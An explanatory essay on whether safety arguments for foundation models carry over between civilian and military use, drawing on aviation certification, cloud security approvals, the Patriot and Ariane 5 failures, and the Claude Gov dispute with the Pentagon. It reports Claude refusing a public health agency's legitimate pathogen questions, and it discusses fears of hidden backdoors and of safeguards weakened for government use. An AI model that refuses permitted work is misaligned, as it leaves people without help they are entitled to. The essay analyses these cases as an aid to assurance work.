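# Does a safety argument for one AI model carry over between civilian and military use?

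## What a safety argument is, and what it means to move one

A foundation model is a large AI model that is trained on broad data and used for many different tasks. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. A hospital can use one to summarise patient records, and an army can use the same one to sort intelligence reports, without anyone training a new model. Hickey (2024) argues in *The GPT Dilemma* that this generality makes civilian models easy to convert to military use. A developer can adapt a medical diagnosis model for battlefield triage, for example.

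The US Defense Department already uses commercial AI models on a large scale. It runs them on ordinary networks and on classified ones, which carry secret information and are cut off from the public internet (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). It is also giving versions of ChatGPT and Grok to three million military and civilian workers (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok*). The department's January 2026 AI strategy calls for arrangements with vendors that put the latest models into military use within 30 days of public release (Holland & Knight 2026, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*).

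Thirty days leaves little time for fresh tests. On release day the developer has one set of safety results, which a civilian customer and a military customer both want to use. If the results convinced the civilian customer, should they convince the military one? The same question comes up in reverse when a company takes over a model that a defence body tested first. Anyone who answers yes relies on transfer, which means using evidence or an argument made for one use to support a safety claim about another.

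### The parts of a safety case

A safety case, also called an assurance case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers use safety cases in nuclear power, aviation and defence. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the British nuclear industry adopted the method in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The reader of a safety case starts by assuming the system is unsafe, and the writer has to persuade them otherwise.

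Suppose a hospital uses a foundation model to suggest drug doses. The hospital claims that the suggestions will seriously injure fewer than one patient in 10,000. Its evidence is 50,000 past cases in which pharmacists compared the model's dose with the correct one. The stated context is that patients are adults with complete records and a pharmacist approves every dose. The argument connects this evidence to the claim by explaining why next year's patients will resemble those in the 50,000 cases and why a pharmacist would notice a bad dose.

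The argument connecting evidence to a claim is easy to leave out. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise a published framework for AI cyber risks in which evidence sits directly under a claim with no argument between them. This omission matters for transfer because, when a model moves to a new customer, the old test results stay true but the reasons for thinking they bear on the claim may no longer hold.

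A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm in a given setting. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses the example of a syringe pump running at the wrong rate. The operating context is the set of tasks, users, data, connected systems, opponents and rules under which people use the model. A hospital ward with a working network and a pharmacist on call is one operating context, and a field station under drone attack is another. A safeguard is a measure that prevents, detects or limits harm, such as a pharmacist's check or a hard upper limit on the dose.

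Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Some risk always remains once the safeguards are in place, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it. A risk threshold is the level above which a use is not acceptable without further action. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that a threshold comes from a judgement about what people will tolerate, and that a safety case can only show whether a system meets it. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a less than one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Who gets to set such a number is disputed.

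The context stated in a safety case can be very broad. Buhl and colleagues allow for a safety case that covers open-ended use by anyone with an account. But that is still a particular context, in which members of the public send their usual mix of requests through the developer's usual filters. A safety case for "general use" therefore usually doesn't cover military use.

### The model and what surrounds it

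A model does not injure anyone on its own. Habli and colleagues point out that help with biological weapons, one of the gravest risks that developers test for, leads to harm only if someone has hostile intent and the means to act on what the model tells them. In the hospital, harm requires a nurse who gives the dose. The safety of a model is therefore different from the safety of the system and organisation around it, which include the software that feeds the model its data, the people who check its output, and the manager who can switch it off.

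McDermid and colleagues call work on the model "upstream" safety and work on the system in its setting "downstream" safety. They give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, it works close to frail people who move unpredictably, so the designers limit its force. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most useful control may be a way to disable the robot before anyone approaches it. The robot is identical in both places, so an engineer who had tested only the robot would not know which control to ask for.

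Most published AI safety tests are upstream tests, which probe a model's answers to isolated prompts. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) argues that real safety depends on who is using the system and why. Even alarming test results can be hard to interpret. McDermid and colleagues note that attempts to talk a model out of its safety training succeeded tens of percent of the time in some evaluations, whereas traditional safety engineers may aim for one unsafe failure in a million hours of operation. Nobody can tell how much this gap matters without knowing what the model is connected to.

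### Four things that can change

If an army takes the hospital's dosing system to a field station, four things can change: the hazards, the conditions and opponents, the accepted risk, and the safeguards.

The army may want the system to suggest which patients to treat first, as well as how much of a drug to give. A wrong ranking is then a new hazard, and none of the hospital's 50,000 cases provides evidence about it. Military work has many hazards that civilian evidence does not cover. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a set of test questions built from military law and doctrine, argues that existing safety benchmarks do not capture the rules of lawful military operations, such as the duty to distinguish combatants from civilians. A developer could have excellent results on all of those benchmarks and still not know whether its model follows that duty.

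The task can also stay the same while the conditions change. Records are missing, twenty casualties arrive at once, and medics type abbreviations that the hospital's pharmacists never used. An enemy may also tamper with the data, which is a much bigger concern for an army than for a hospital.

The accepted level of risk can rise or fall even if nothing else changes. A commander may tolerate more dosing errors than a hospital board because delay kills the wounded, or fewer because no second doctor is available to correct them. If the army allows no more than one serious injury in 100,000, a sound demonstration that the rate is at most one in 10,000 does not meet its requirement.

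The field station lacks one of the hospital's safeguards, the pharmacist. The hospital's figures may have been so good because the pharmacist caught the model's mistakes, and in that case the army would get the same mistakes without a pharmacist to catch them. Retraining a model for military work, or removing a filter that blocked legitimate military questions, raises the same problem.

Any one of these four changes can break the argument on its own. Some changes help. For example, a classified network has no anonymous public users, which reduces or removes a few of the hazards of public release. Someone still has to show this, because the civilian safety case will not contain the reasoning.

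### The same model with two failure rates

Part of this reduces to arithmetic. Sort everything a customer asks of a model into kinds of situation. Then:

overall failure rate = the sum, over all kinds of situation, of (share of use × failure rate in that kind)

The formula is standard in software reliability. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) builds a version of it into a safety case for image classifiers. Two of the researchers were from Britain's defence laboratory. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) uses the formula to explain why the same program can fail at different rates for two customers.

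Suppose a model fails on 0.01% of ordinary requests and 5% of conflict-related ones, and that conflict-related requests make up 0.1% of civilian use and 40% of military use. These numbers are all invented.

| Use | Kind of request | Share of use | Failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian | Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.01% | 0.010% |
| Civilian | Conflict-related | 0.1% | 5% | 0.005% |
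| **Civilian total** | | | | **about 0.015%** |
| Military | Ordinary | 60% | 0.01% | 0.006% |
| Military | Conflict-related | 40% | 5% | 2.000% |
| **Military total** | | | | **about 2%** |

The same model fails on roughly one in 6,700 of the civilian customer's requests and one in 50 of the military customer's. Using the military rate to predict civilian failures would overestimate them by a factor of more than 130, and using the civilian rate for military work would underestimate them by the same factor.

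The way the civilian customer measured its figure creates a further problem. If 10,000 requests are drawn at random from civilian use, about ten will concern conflict, and a model that fails 5% of such requests has a 60% chance of passing all ten. The civilian test therefore gives the wrong total for military use and also provides almost no information about conflict requests, the one row of the table that determines the military result.

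A model's accuracy can vary widely between tasks. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses two sets of reading questions on which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 90.9% and 55.2%. Weighting those scores by task mix, a customer whose work was nine tenths the easier kind could expect about 87% correct answers, and a customer with the reverse mix about 59%. The researchers chose their task mixes for illustration and did not measure them from real customers, so their result shows how task mix can affect reliability, but not how much it does in practice.

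The same is true of rare faults. Zhao recalls a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults would each come up, on average, once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing a hundred of those prevents 0.02 failures a year, while fixing a single fault that comes up every five years prevents ten times as many. A developer who looks for faults before a public release will sensibly leave the 5,000-year ones alone, but that interval describes how often civilian customers encounter the fault, and another customer may encounter it every week.

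The totals in the table do not transfer. The army could still measure its own mix of requests and recalculate the total from the civilian failure rates if three conditions held: the kinds of request are the same for both customers, the model fails equally often within each kind, and both customers count the same things as failures. None of these is safe to assume. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which reformatting prompts without changing their meaning shifted the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older Meta model, by as much as 76 percentage points. The medics' abbreviations could have a similar effect. A new system prompt, document store or filter can also shift the failure rates, and these routinely differ between public and military services. An opponent who looks for requests that fail also changes the share of each kind of request.

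What counts as a failure depends on the hazards. For a system that reads traffic lights, Dong and colleagues treat mistaking red for green as a safety problem and mistaking green for red as a performance problem. The formula alone counts both errors equally. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues warn that a system can be reliable but unsafe if its rare failures are catastrophic, or safe but unreliable if it often fails harmlessly. A failure rate of 2% might be tolerable for a model that drafts supply forms, but it would need a very different defence for one that picks targets.

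### Three positions on transfer

Opinions on how much carries over range from nearly everything to nothing. Anthropic is near the first end. In *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), it offered the reassurance that these models "underwent the same rigorous safety testing" as its others, which implies that the same tests will do for both kinds of customer. Khlaaf and Myers West come closest to the opposite view. They hold that nobody can assess safety in the abstract and that general benchmarks do not support claims about military tasks such as target acquisition, much as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, never a "generic" vehicle. McDermid and colleagues stand in between. They think model tests can reveal the general ways a model goes wrong, for instance when the data it receives stop resembling its training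 data, and that an analyst can then work out what each failure would do in a given setting. They know this is difficult. One of them advised on an electric car motor that engineers hoped to analyse separately from any particular car, but it could be fitted in so many ways, at each wheel or on an axle, that the analysis was harder than it would have been for an actual car design.

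## Earlier practice: converted airliners, cloud security approvals and two failures of reused software

Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft for particular conditions, but air forces routinely fly converted airliners that rely on civil certificates. Defence buyers of cloud computing similarly reuse civilian security approvals. Both practices depend on a written record of what the first approval covered. A missile battery in 1991 and a rocket in 1996 failed after engineers reused software without checking the conditions under which it had worked before.

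### A tanker with civil and military certificates

The KC-46 is a US Air Force tanker that Boeing builds from its 767 airliner. In *Life Cycle Management of Military Commercial Derivative Aircraft*, Clayton, Younossi and colleagues (2023) list shorter development and lower risk among the reasons to buy converted airliners. Part of the saving comes from reusing the work of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil regulator.

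The KC-46 tanker needed two FAA certificates, according to Military Embedded Systems' *FAA certification is complete for the Boeing-built KC-46 aircraft*. The first, from December 2017, covers the basic aircraft. For the second, the test team showed that the refuelling systems met FAA criteria. Boeing also flew separate tests for an Air Force certificate, covering refuelling again as well as defensive and other military systems. The tanker now flies on a military airworthiness certificate based on the FAA-approved design, according to the U.S. Air Force's maintenance rules (2025).

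The U.S. Air Force's *Commercial Derivative Aircraft Airworthiness* (2021) sets the rule for dividing the work. The Air Force accepts FAA certification when its planned configuration (the equipment on board), usage (what crews do with the aircraft) and environment (the conditions they fly in) are consistent with what the FAA certified. An aircraft that carries passengers between air bases can match on all three, and the Air Force requires FAA certification for passenger transports. Refuelling another aircraft in flight or firing countermeasures puts loads on the airframe that no airline flight does, so Air Force engineers assess those loads against a military handbook.

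The FAA generally won't certify guns, missiles, bombing systems or electronic jammers. For other military equipment, the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures For Military Commercial Derivative Aircraft* (2015) provides four levels of approval, and the level determines how much the military still has to show.

| Level | What the FAA approves | What the military still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Equipment, installation and operation | That the equipment meets the needs of the mission |
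| Limited | Equipment and installation, with restrictions on civil use | That the equipment performs its intended function |
| Safe carriage | Equipment on board but disconnected | That it is safe to operate |
| Provisions only | Mounts, wiring and power supply | That the equipment is safe to install and to operate |

Under a safe-carriage approval, for example, the FAA has checked that a disconnected box of electronics does no harm through its weight or its effect on the airflow. The Air Force can rely on that finding, but the finding does not cover what happens when the box is switched on.

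Both agencies use the term "seam" for the place where civil and military approvals meet, and it requires additional work. The U.S. Air Force may have to reassess something the FAA has already certified if military use affects it. For example, a wing certified for airline flying may need new analysis if crews will fly the aircraft low and turn hard. The contractor may also have to redo the hazard analysis for the whole aircraft. If the design changes so much that the FAA removes the aircraft from its certificate, the Air Force stops treating it as a converted airliner and reassesses it against the military handbook.

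Evidence from military testing can also support civil approval, but the FAA sets conditions. The applicant must show that the tests satisfy the civil requirements for the place where the equipment will operate. The test records must be complete, and the item tested must represent the one that will fly. Similarity to other approved military hardware isn't enough. The FAA also doesn't apply the military's risk tolerance to civil certification, because an air force may accept more danger for missions that include combat.

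All this is possible because the design stays fixed and people can write down the flying conditions. Each aircraft comes with a form that lists every departure from the approved design. If a manufacturer changes the design without approval, the FAA no longer considers the original product airworthy.

The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, from Britain's Military Aviation Authority, explains that a manufacturer, a maintenance firm and an airline can each make their own safety argument because commercial flying happens in a stable, well-understood context. Military flying varies too much for that, so the regulator wants one combined argument that covers the aircraft, its people and its surroundings. The reusable civil part has to fit inside this larger argument, an arrangement that safety engineers call a modular safety case.

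### Civilian approval as the first layer of cloud security

FedRAMP is the US government's common scheme for checking the security of cloud services. An independent assessor examines a service once, and many agencies can reuse the result. The Defense Department starts with this assessment and adds requirements, a method it calls FedRAMP+. The rules are in the Defense Information Systems Agency's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025).

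The additions depend on the Impact Level, which combines the sensitivity of the information with the damage a breach could do. Level 2 is for public and other low-sensitivity information. Level 4 is for controlled unclassified information, which the law or government policy requires agencies to protect. Level 5 adds unclassified national security systems, and Level 6 covers classified information up to SECRET. Levels 1 and 3 no longer exist.

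A civilian FedRAMP approval meets nearly all the requirements at Level 2, the lowest level. HSToday's *DISA Streamlines Approach to Cloud Authorizations* describes a blanket decision by DISA that let defence bodies put Level 2 data on any service with a "Moderate" FedRAMP approval. Knox Systems' *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2026), a vendor's guide, explains how the requirements increase at higher levels. At Level 4 the provider needs a Moderate or High approval, extra defence controls and a connection through the department's own gateway. Level 5 requires a High approval, and Level 6 runs on dedicated classified infrastructure. FedRAMP has since renamed Low, Moderate and High as classes B, C and D, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

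DISA's approval is provisional, and the official responsible for a mission must still decide whether to accept the risk to the mission's information before the cloud can be used for it. A company that puts its application on an approved cloud inherits the findings about the layers underneath, but DISA assesses the application separately. Any company that offers Claude or ChatGPT for defence data in the cloud has to go through this process.

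The method relies on officials at each layer doing their part. In 2023 the DoD Office of Inspector General reviewed five defence cloud systems and recommended that the Army, Air Force and Navy re-evaluate the authorizations of all five. It also wanted cloud providers to fix every vulnerability or document why the remaining risk to the mission was low.

Cloud approvals are the closest existing precedent for transferring AI evidence, since they involve the same kinds of companies and customers. But they cover security, meaning the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. The hospital's dosing model could recommend ten times the correct dose while every security control works perfectly, because nobody has stolen or tampered with the patient's record and the service is running normally. A Level 6 approval therefore provides almost no evidence about whether a model's advice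 is sound, although it is good evidence that the provider can protect secrets.

### Patriot: a clock that ran too long

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air defence battery there was meant to stop such missiles but never fired at this one. The official account is *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency.

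When a Patriot radar detects an object, the computer uses the object's velocity and the time of the last detection to predict where it will appear next. It then searches only that patch of sky, called the range gate. If the prediction is too inaccurate, the object passes outside the gate and the system loses track of it.

The system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To make a prediction, the computer had to convert this count into seconds, which amounts to multiplying it by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, much as one third does in decimal, and the Patriot's registers held only 24 bits. The computer dropped the rest, and each tenth of a second came out about 0.000000095 seconds short. In 100 hours there are 3.6 million tenths of a second, and 3.6 million times 0.000000095 is about 0.34 seconds. The GAO worked out how the error grew:

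| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours the target was outside the gate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

The rounding error was in the Patriot from the start, but it hardly mattered in the conditions the designers expected. They built the system to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound (Mach 2), and they expected crews to move it after a few hours to avoid being found. The shift grows in proportion to the target's speed and to the running time. Scaled from the GAO's figures, it would be roughly 11 metres for an aircraft at Mach 2 after four hours. In Saudi Arabia the targets flew at about Mach 5 and the batteries stayed in place.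 The Army could not have discovered this problem from a record of short deployments in Europe, however long and spotless.

Israeli crews had found the problem in data recorded from their own Patriots. On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, they reported that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. US commanders had chosen not to use recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down. Army officials thought the Israeli experience was atypical and assumed that other crews didn't run the system for so long. They still corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned crews about "very long run times" but didn't say how long that was. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in about 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

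Dhahran shows that evidence from one user can count for another. The Israeli data applied directly to the American batteries because the machine and the fault were the same. The Army only needed to find out how many hours its own crews were running the batteries.

### Ariane 5: a protection that the old rocket didn't need

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded on 4 June 1996, less than 40 seconds after lift-off. The official inquiry's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the loss to guidance software that engineers had reused from Ariane 4.

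The faulty code aligned the guidance unit before launch and served no purpose in flight. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, to allow a quick restart if controllers halted the countdown at the last moment. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they didn't want to change software that worked.

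One value in this code depended on the rocket's horizontal speed. The software converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit one, which can be no larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, and about 30 seconds into the flight the value exceeded that limit. The guidance computer shut down, as its specification required for any such error. The backup couldn't take over because it ran identical software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The main computer then treated a diagnostic message from the failed guidance computer as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, which turned the rocket so sharply that the air tore it apart.

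The engineers found seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the processor load below 80%, believing that these values were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of the horizontal value on Ariane 4, whose flight path kept it well below the limit.

The project partners then agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the guidance unit's requirements, so nobody tested the unit against it. The unit's other tests were rigorous and went beyond the physical conditions that engineers expected on Ariane 5. The project had planned to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight but dropped the plan in 1992, partly because it considered the units fully qualified already. After the accident, investigators ran the software with the actual flight path and reproduced the failure.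 Lions concluded that treating earlier use on Ariane 4 as validation was risky, and recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the code and check it against the new conditions.

### When a good record counts as evidence

Engineers call this kind of reasoning a proven-in-use argument. If a component has worked well in service, its record can replace some of the evidence otherwise needed from design reviews and tests. This is often reasonable, since a valve with 20 years of trouble-free use may deserve more trust than a new one with thorough documentation.

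IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, allows the argument only for a component with a clearly restricted and specified function. The record must come from a specific configuration of that component, and the new conditions of use must be the same as the old ones or sufficiently similar. Where they differ, the engineer must cover the difference with analysis and testing. These requirements are similar to the FAA's conditions for reusing military test data. Ariane 5 and the Patriot system in the Gulf both failed the requirement on conditions of use.

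The record also needs to be long. If dangerous failures occur at random, it takes about three million hours without one to show, with 95% confidence, that they happen less than once in a million hours. The calculation only works if those hours resemble future use. A thousand Patriot batteries that each ran for four hours would have accumulated 4,000 hours without showing how a battery behaves after running for a hundred. Someone must also be able to notice the failures, and crews without data recorders could easily have missed a shift of a few dozen metres.

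Popular chatbots answer so many requests that their record is evidence about how they handle common ones, but this volume doesn't satisfy the other conditions for a proven-in-use argument.

### Why a foundation model is harder to divide

A general model has no restricted and specified function, because buyers want it for its generality. The Ariane engineers could have found in the code the range of horizontal speeds that the guidance software could handle. No developer can say as definitely which requests its model handles safely, because there is no complete specification of correct behaviour to test against and no list of unprotected variables to inspect. A buyer can partly address this by specifying a narrow job, such as sorting supply requests, and blocking all other uses, though the model itself remains general.

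Another technique from aviation is to isolate the part that nobody can certify. The FAA can approve military software that doesn't meet its usual standards if the software only receives data from the aircraft's systems and sends nothing back that could interfere with them. A defence body could likewise let a model read from a database but not write to it. This removes some hazards, but not those that arise when a person acts on the model's output.

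Updates are a second difficulty. The Pentagon wants new models within 30 days of public release, but evidence about one version applies less well to the next. Cloud services also change constantly, and they keep their approvals through continuous monitoring, including monthly reports and scans. That works because an assessor can check after a change whether, for instance, the access controls are still in place. Nobody has an equally short checklist for whether a new model still behaves as the old one did. Freezing the version would keep the evidence relevant, but any faults would go uncorrected. The Army modified the Patriot's software six times during the Gulf conflict, and the soldiers at Dhahran died before a correction reached them.

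A safety argument also depends on the conditions of use. The British Military Aviation Authority warns that it is hard to make a single convincing safety claim for a system with many uses unless someone sets boundaries. For an aircraft, the boundaries are largely quantities such as speed, altitude and load. Engineers can test an airframe near its limits and infer much about how it behaves within them, because metal mostly bends before it breaks. Software can fail without warning. The value that destroyed Ariane 5 was harmless up to 32,767 and caused the failure once it went higher. That limit was a number, so anyone who knew the flight path could have checked it. A language model's accuracy can change when someone reformats the prompt, and no one can list in advance all the wordings and documents it will be given. The people who deploy the model therefore have to set the boundaries, by deciding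 which tasks, users and data to allow, and then enforce them.

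## Claude and ChatGPT on the Pentagon's classified networks

In early 2026 Anthropic and the US Defense Department disagreed over who sets the limits for a model on military networks. On 27 February the department, which the government now calls the Department of War, announced that it would treat Anthropic as a supply chain risk and stop using Claude. The same day OpenAI agreed to run its own models on classified networks. Anthropic sued, and the court papers describe in unusual detail how a civilian model changes before it enters classified use.

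Anthropic built a separate set of models, called Claude Gov, and handed them over, leaving contract terms as its main control. OpenAI says it will run its models for the Pentagon from the cloud and keep its own safeguards around them. This difference affects how much of the civilian safety evidence still holds.

### What changed between Claude and Claude Gov

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the department has had Claude Gov since March 2025, through partner companies' platforms. When Anthropic announced these models that June, it said it had built them based on customers' feedback. They refuse less often when handling classified material, and are better at interpreting intelligence documents and cybersecurity data and at languages that matter to national security.

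Anthropic said that Claude Gov had the same safety testing as its other models. This is useful because results obtained on Claude Gov itself do not have to be carried over from a civilian model. But a model that refuses less will probably give different results on some of the tests, and the announcement contained no figures. The tests also cover only the subjects they cover for Anthropic's other models. If none of them requires a model to weigh two contradictory intelligence reports, for example, they provide no evidence about how Claude Gov performs that task.

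The most detailed public comparison of commercial Claude and Claude Gov is in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin decided Anthropic's first lawsuit. Commercial Claude has three layers of protection, and Claude Gov has only some of this protection.

| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov | Does the civilian evidence still apply? |
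|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Training to follow human values and intentions more reliably | A custom model that refuses less with classified material | Partly: general tendencies may carry over, but refusals need fresh tests |
| Real-time safeguards | Detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful, and sometimes intervene | Record a risk score for each prompt; Anthropic can't see the scores, and the safeguard can't intervene | No |
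| Usage policy | The full list of restrictions | Fewer restrictions, which Anthropic can enforce only through the contract | No |

The training layer is the most likely to carry over. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit's opinion in a second lawsuit, describes it. Anthropic disables certain tasks outright, such as making biological or nuclear weapons, and trains Claude on a written "constitution" of principles, such as balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm. A custom version presumably keeps much of this, so civilian test results support a reasonable first guess about how Claude Gov behaves and are a good guide to what its testers should check first.

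The difference can be large for the real-time safeguards. In an invented example, commercial Claude goes along with 5% of harmful requests and the real-time safeguards stop nine in ten of those, so harmful answers reach the user 0.5% of the time. Without any intervention, the rate is 5%, or 10% if retraining has doubled the model's own failure rate. A customer who saw only the 0.5% figure could not work out the other two. A developer that wants its evidence to be reusable has to publish the results for each layer separately.

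A reasonable defence of the weaker safeguard is that users of a classified network have passed security checks, whereas the commercial safeguard has to deal with anonymous members of the public, some of whom want to do harm. The share of malicious requests could easily fall by more than the protection does, but that would have to be shown. A malicious insider with a clearance can also reach far more damaging material than a stranger can. Filters against misuse do little about honest mistakes, which vetted users will encounter as often as anyone else.

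The change also prevents Anthropic from seeing the department's prompts or the risk scores, so the scores are useful only if someone in government reads them. The company told the court that it had "only ever received positive feedback" about Claude's performance from government customers, apart from the argument over usage restrictions. This is weak evidence of safety because Anthropic hears only about the failures that customers notice and choose to report. Similarly, the US Army heard little about the Patriot's clock from crews that had no data recorders.

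Under the usage policy, customers agree not to use Claude for certain applications for which it "has not been developed or is not ready", a little like the operating limits on an aircraft's certificate. By January 2026 the military policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The two remaining bans were on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the federal court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic cannot technically enforce these bans or directly see how the Pentagon uses the model.

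The department and outside cloud providers produce new evidence by running their own security tests and evaluations before each new Claude model goes into use. They give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises this work. A change of operating context calls for evaluations of this kind, and if they are thorough, they matter more than anything in the June 2025 announcement. The public cannot judge them because it has no access to the results.

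The department's other approvals of Claude covered only security. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in June 2025 Claude received authorization for cloud work up to Impact Level 5. A contract worth up to $200 million followed in July.

### Refusals at a public health agency

The change of setting can also make a safeguard too strict. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. The public accounts don't include the prompts, but a disease agency has good reason to ask about dangerous pathogens, and it makes sense to train a model for the general public to be careful with such questions. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to adapt the service to the agency's mission. When it discussed the matter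 with the Pentagon, the company described the problem as almost resolved.

Civilian safety evidence didn't carry over to the CDC, even though the CDC is also a civilian agency. Claude would have scored high on a test that counted every refusal of a pathogen question as a success, but refusing such questions was a failure at the CDC. If someone adjusts the model or a filter to allow such answers, the safety argument also needs new tests of what else the model will now answer.

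The two courts drew different conclusions from such refusals. The Northern District of California found nothing to suggest that the CDC considered the limits malicious or negligent, or that it was unhappy with the fix. The D.C. Circuit counted it against Anthropic that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

### Why Anthropic kept two bans

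The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its platform that gives staff access to commercial AI models. It asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the bans in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department. He wrote that Anthropic didn't believe Claude was safe for these two uses, given its training and testing. He added that the proposals came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and weren't an attempt to second-guess the department's expertise in running operations.

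Anthropic's objection to using Claude for autonomous warfare is an ordinary safety argument. The company thought Claude wasn't yet reliable enough, given how grave a mistake would be. It didn't have to prove that Claude would fail, because in a safety case whoever wants to use the system has to show that it's safe. Showing with 95% confidence that a system picks a wrong target less than once in 10,000 decisions takes about 30,000 realistic trials without an error. Chatbot conversations and intelligence summaries don't count as such trials.

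The argument on surveillance is only partly technical. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and testers could measure how often that happens. But the company also argued that AI enables new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. That problem is legal and political, and a model with a perfect test record would make it worse because it would be better at surveillance.

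Anthropic also told the court that giving up these limits would contradict its "deeply held values". Its position therefore combined evidence about Claude with a view of what Claude should be used for. The department could reasonably accept such evidence from a supplier but object to the supplier's view on use. Neither lawsuit settled whether Anthropic was right about Claude's reliability. Judge Lin treated it as undisputed that the company held this belief and didn't need to decide whether it was correct.

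### Why the Pentagon called the limits a risk

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's undisputed account, he called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", and he didn't suggest that the model was unsafe or insecure. But he said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude, which it refused to do.

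Michael gave the department's reasons in a four-page memo on 2 March. He argued that terms stricter than the law gave Anthropic an "operational veto", which made it a supply chain risk. He said the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation if it thought someone had crossed its red lines. He also warned that new data from Anthropic could make the model worse, and that a model too opaque to inspect could contain hidden biases or backdoors.

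The department had a serious safety concern, whatever one thinks of how it acted on it. A refusal that a developer sees as a safeguard can endanger a unit under attack, and a commander has good reason to ask who decided when the tool would stop working. The hospital in the earlier example would also object if the maker of its dosing software kept the right to decide which patients it could treat. Michael recalled that Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the department could telephone for an exception to a red line. That arrangement is hard to defend as a wartime operating procedure.

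However, the memo confused a contract term with a technical control. The Northern District of California found it undisputed that a Claude model doesn't change once the department has installed it, and that Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down. A contract clause couldn't have stopped Claude during a battle. The government then changed its argument. On 17 March, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter or cut off the model before or during an operation. By 24 March, his next declaration dealt only with the risk that a future version might contain something harmful.

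### Two rulings and the problem of updates

The two lawsuits concerned similar laws, and Anthropic won one and lost the other. On 27 August 2026 Judge Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair procedure. She also held that the first law, which refers to sabotage by an "adversary", didn't apply to a company that argues openly about contract terms. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

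On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the second law, which refers to "any person" and does not use the word "adversary". The majority found that the department had ample grounds to see a security risk, because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and a dispute over a current military operation had left the department unsure whether the model would perform. In Judge Lin's account of what seems to be the same episode, an Anthropic executive had questioned a use of Claude while talking to a software vendor, but nobody at the company tried to stop that use, and Amodei later confirmed that he had no objection.

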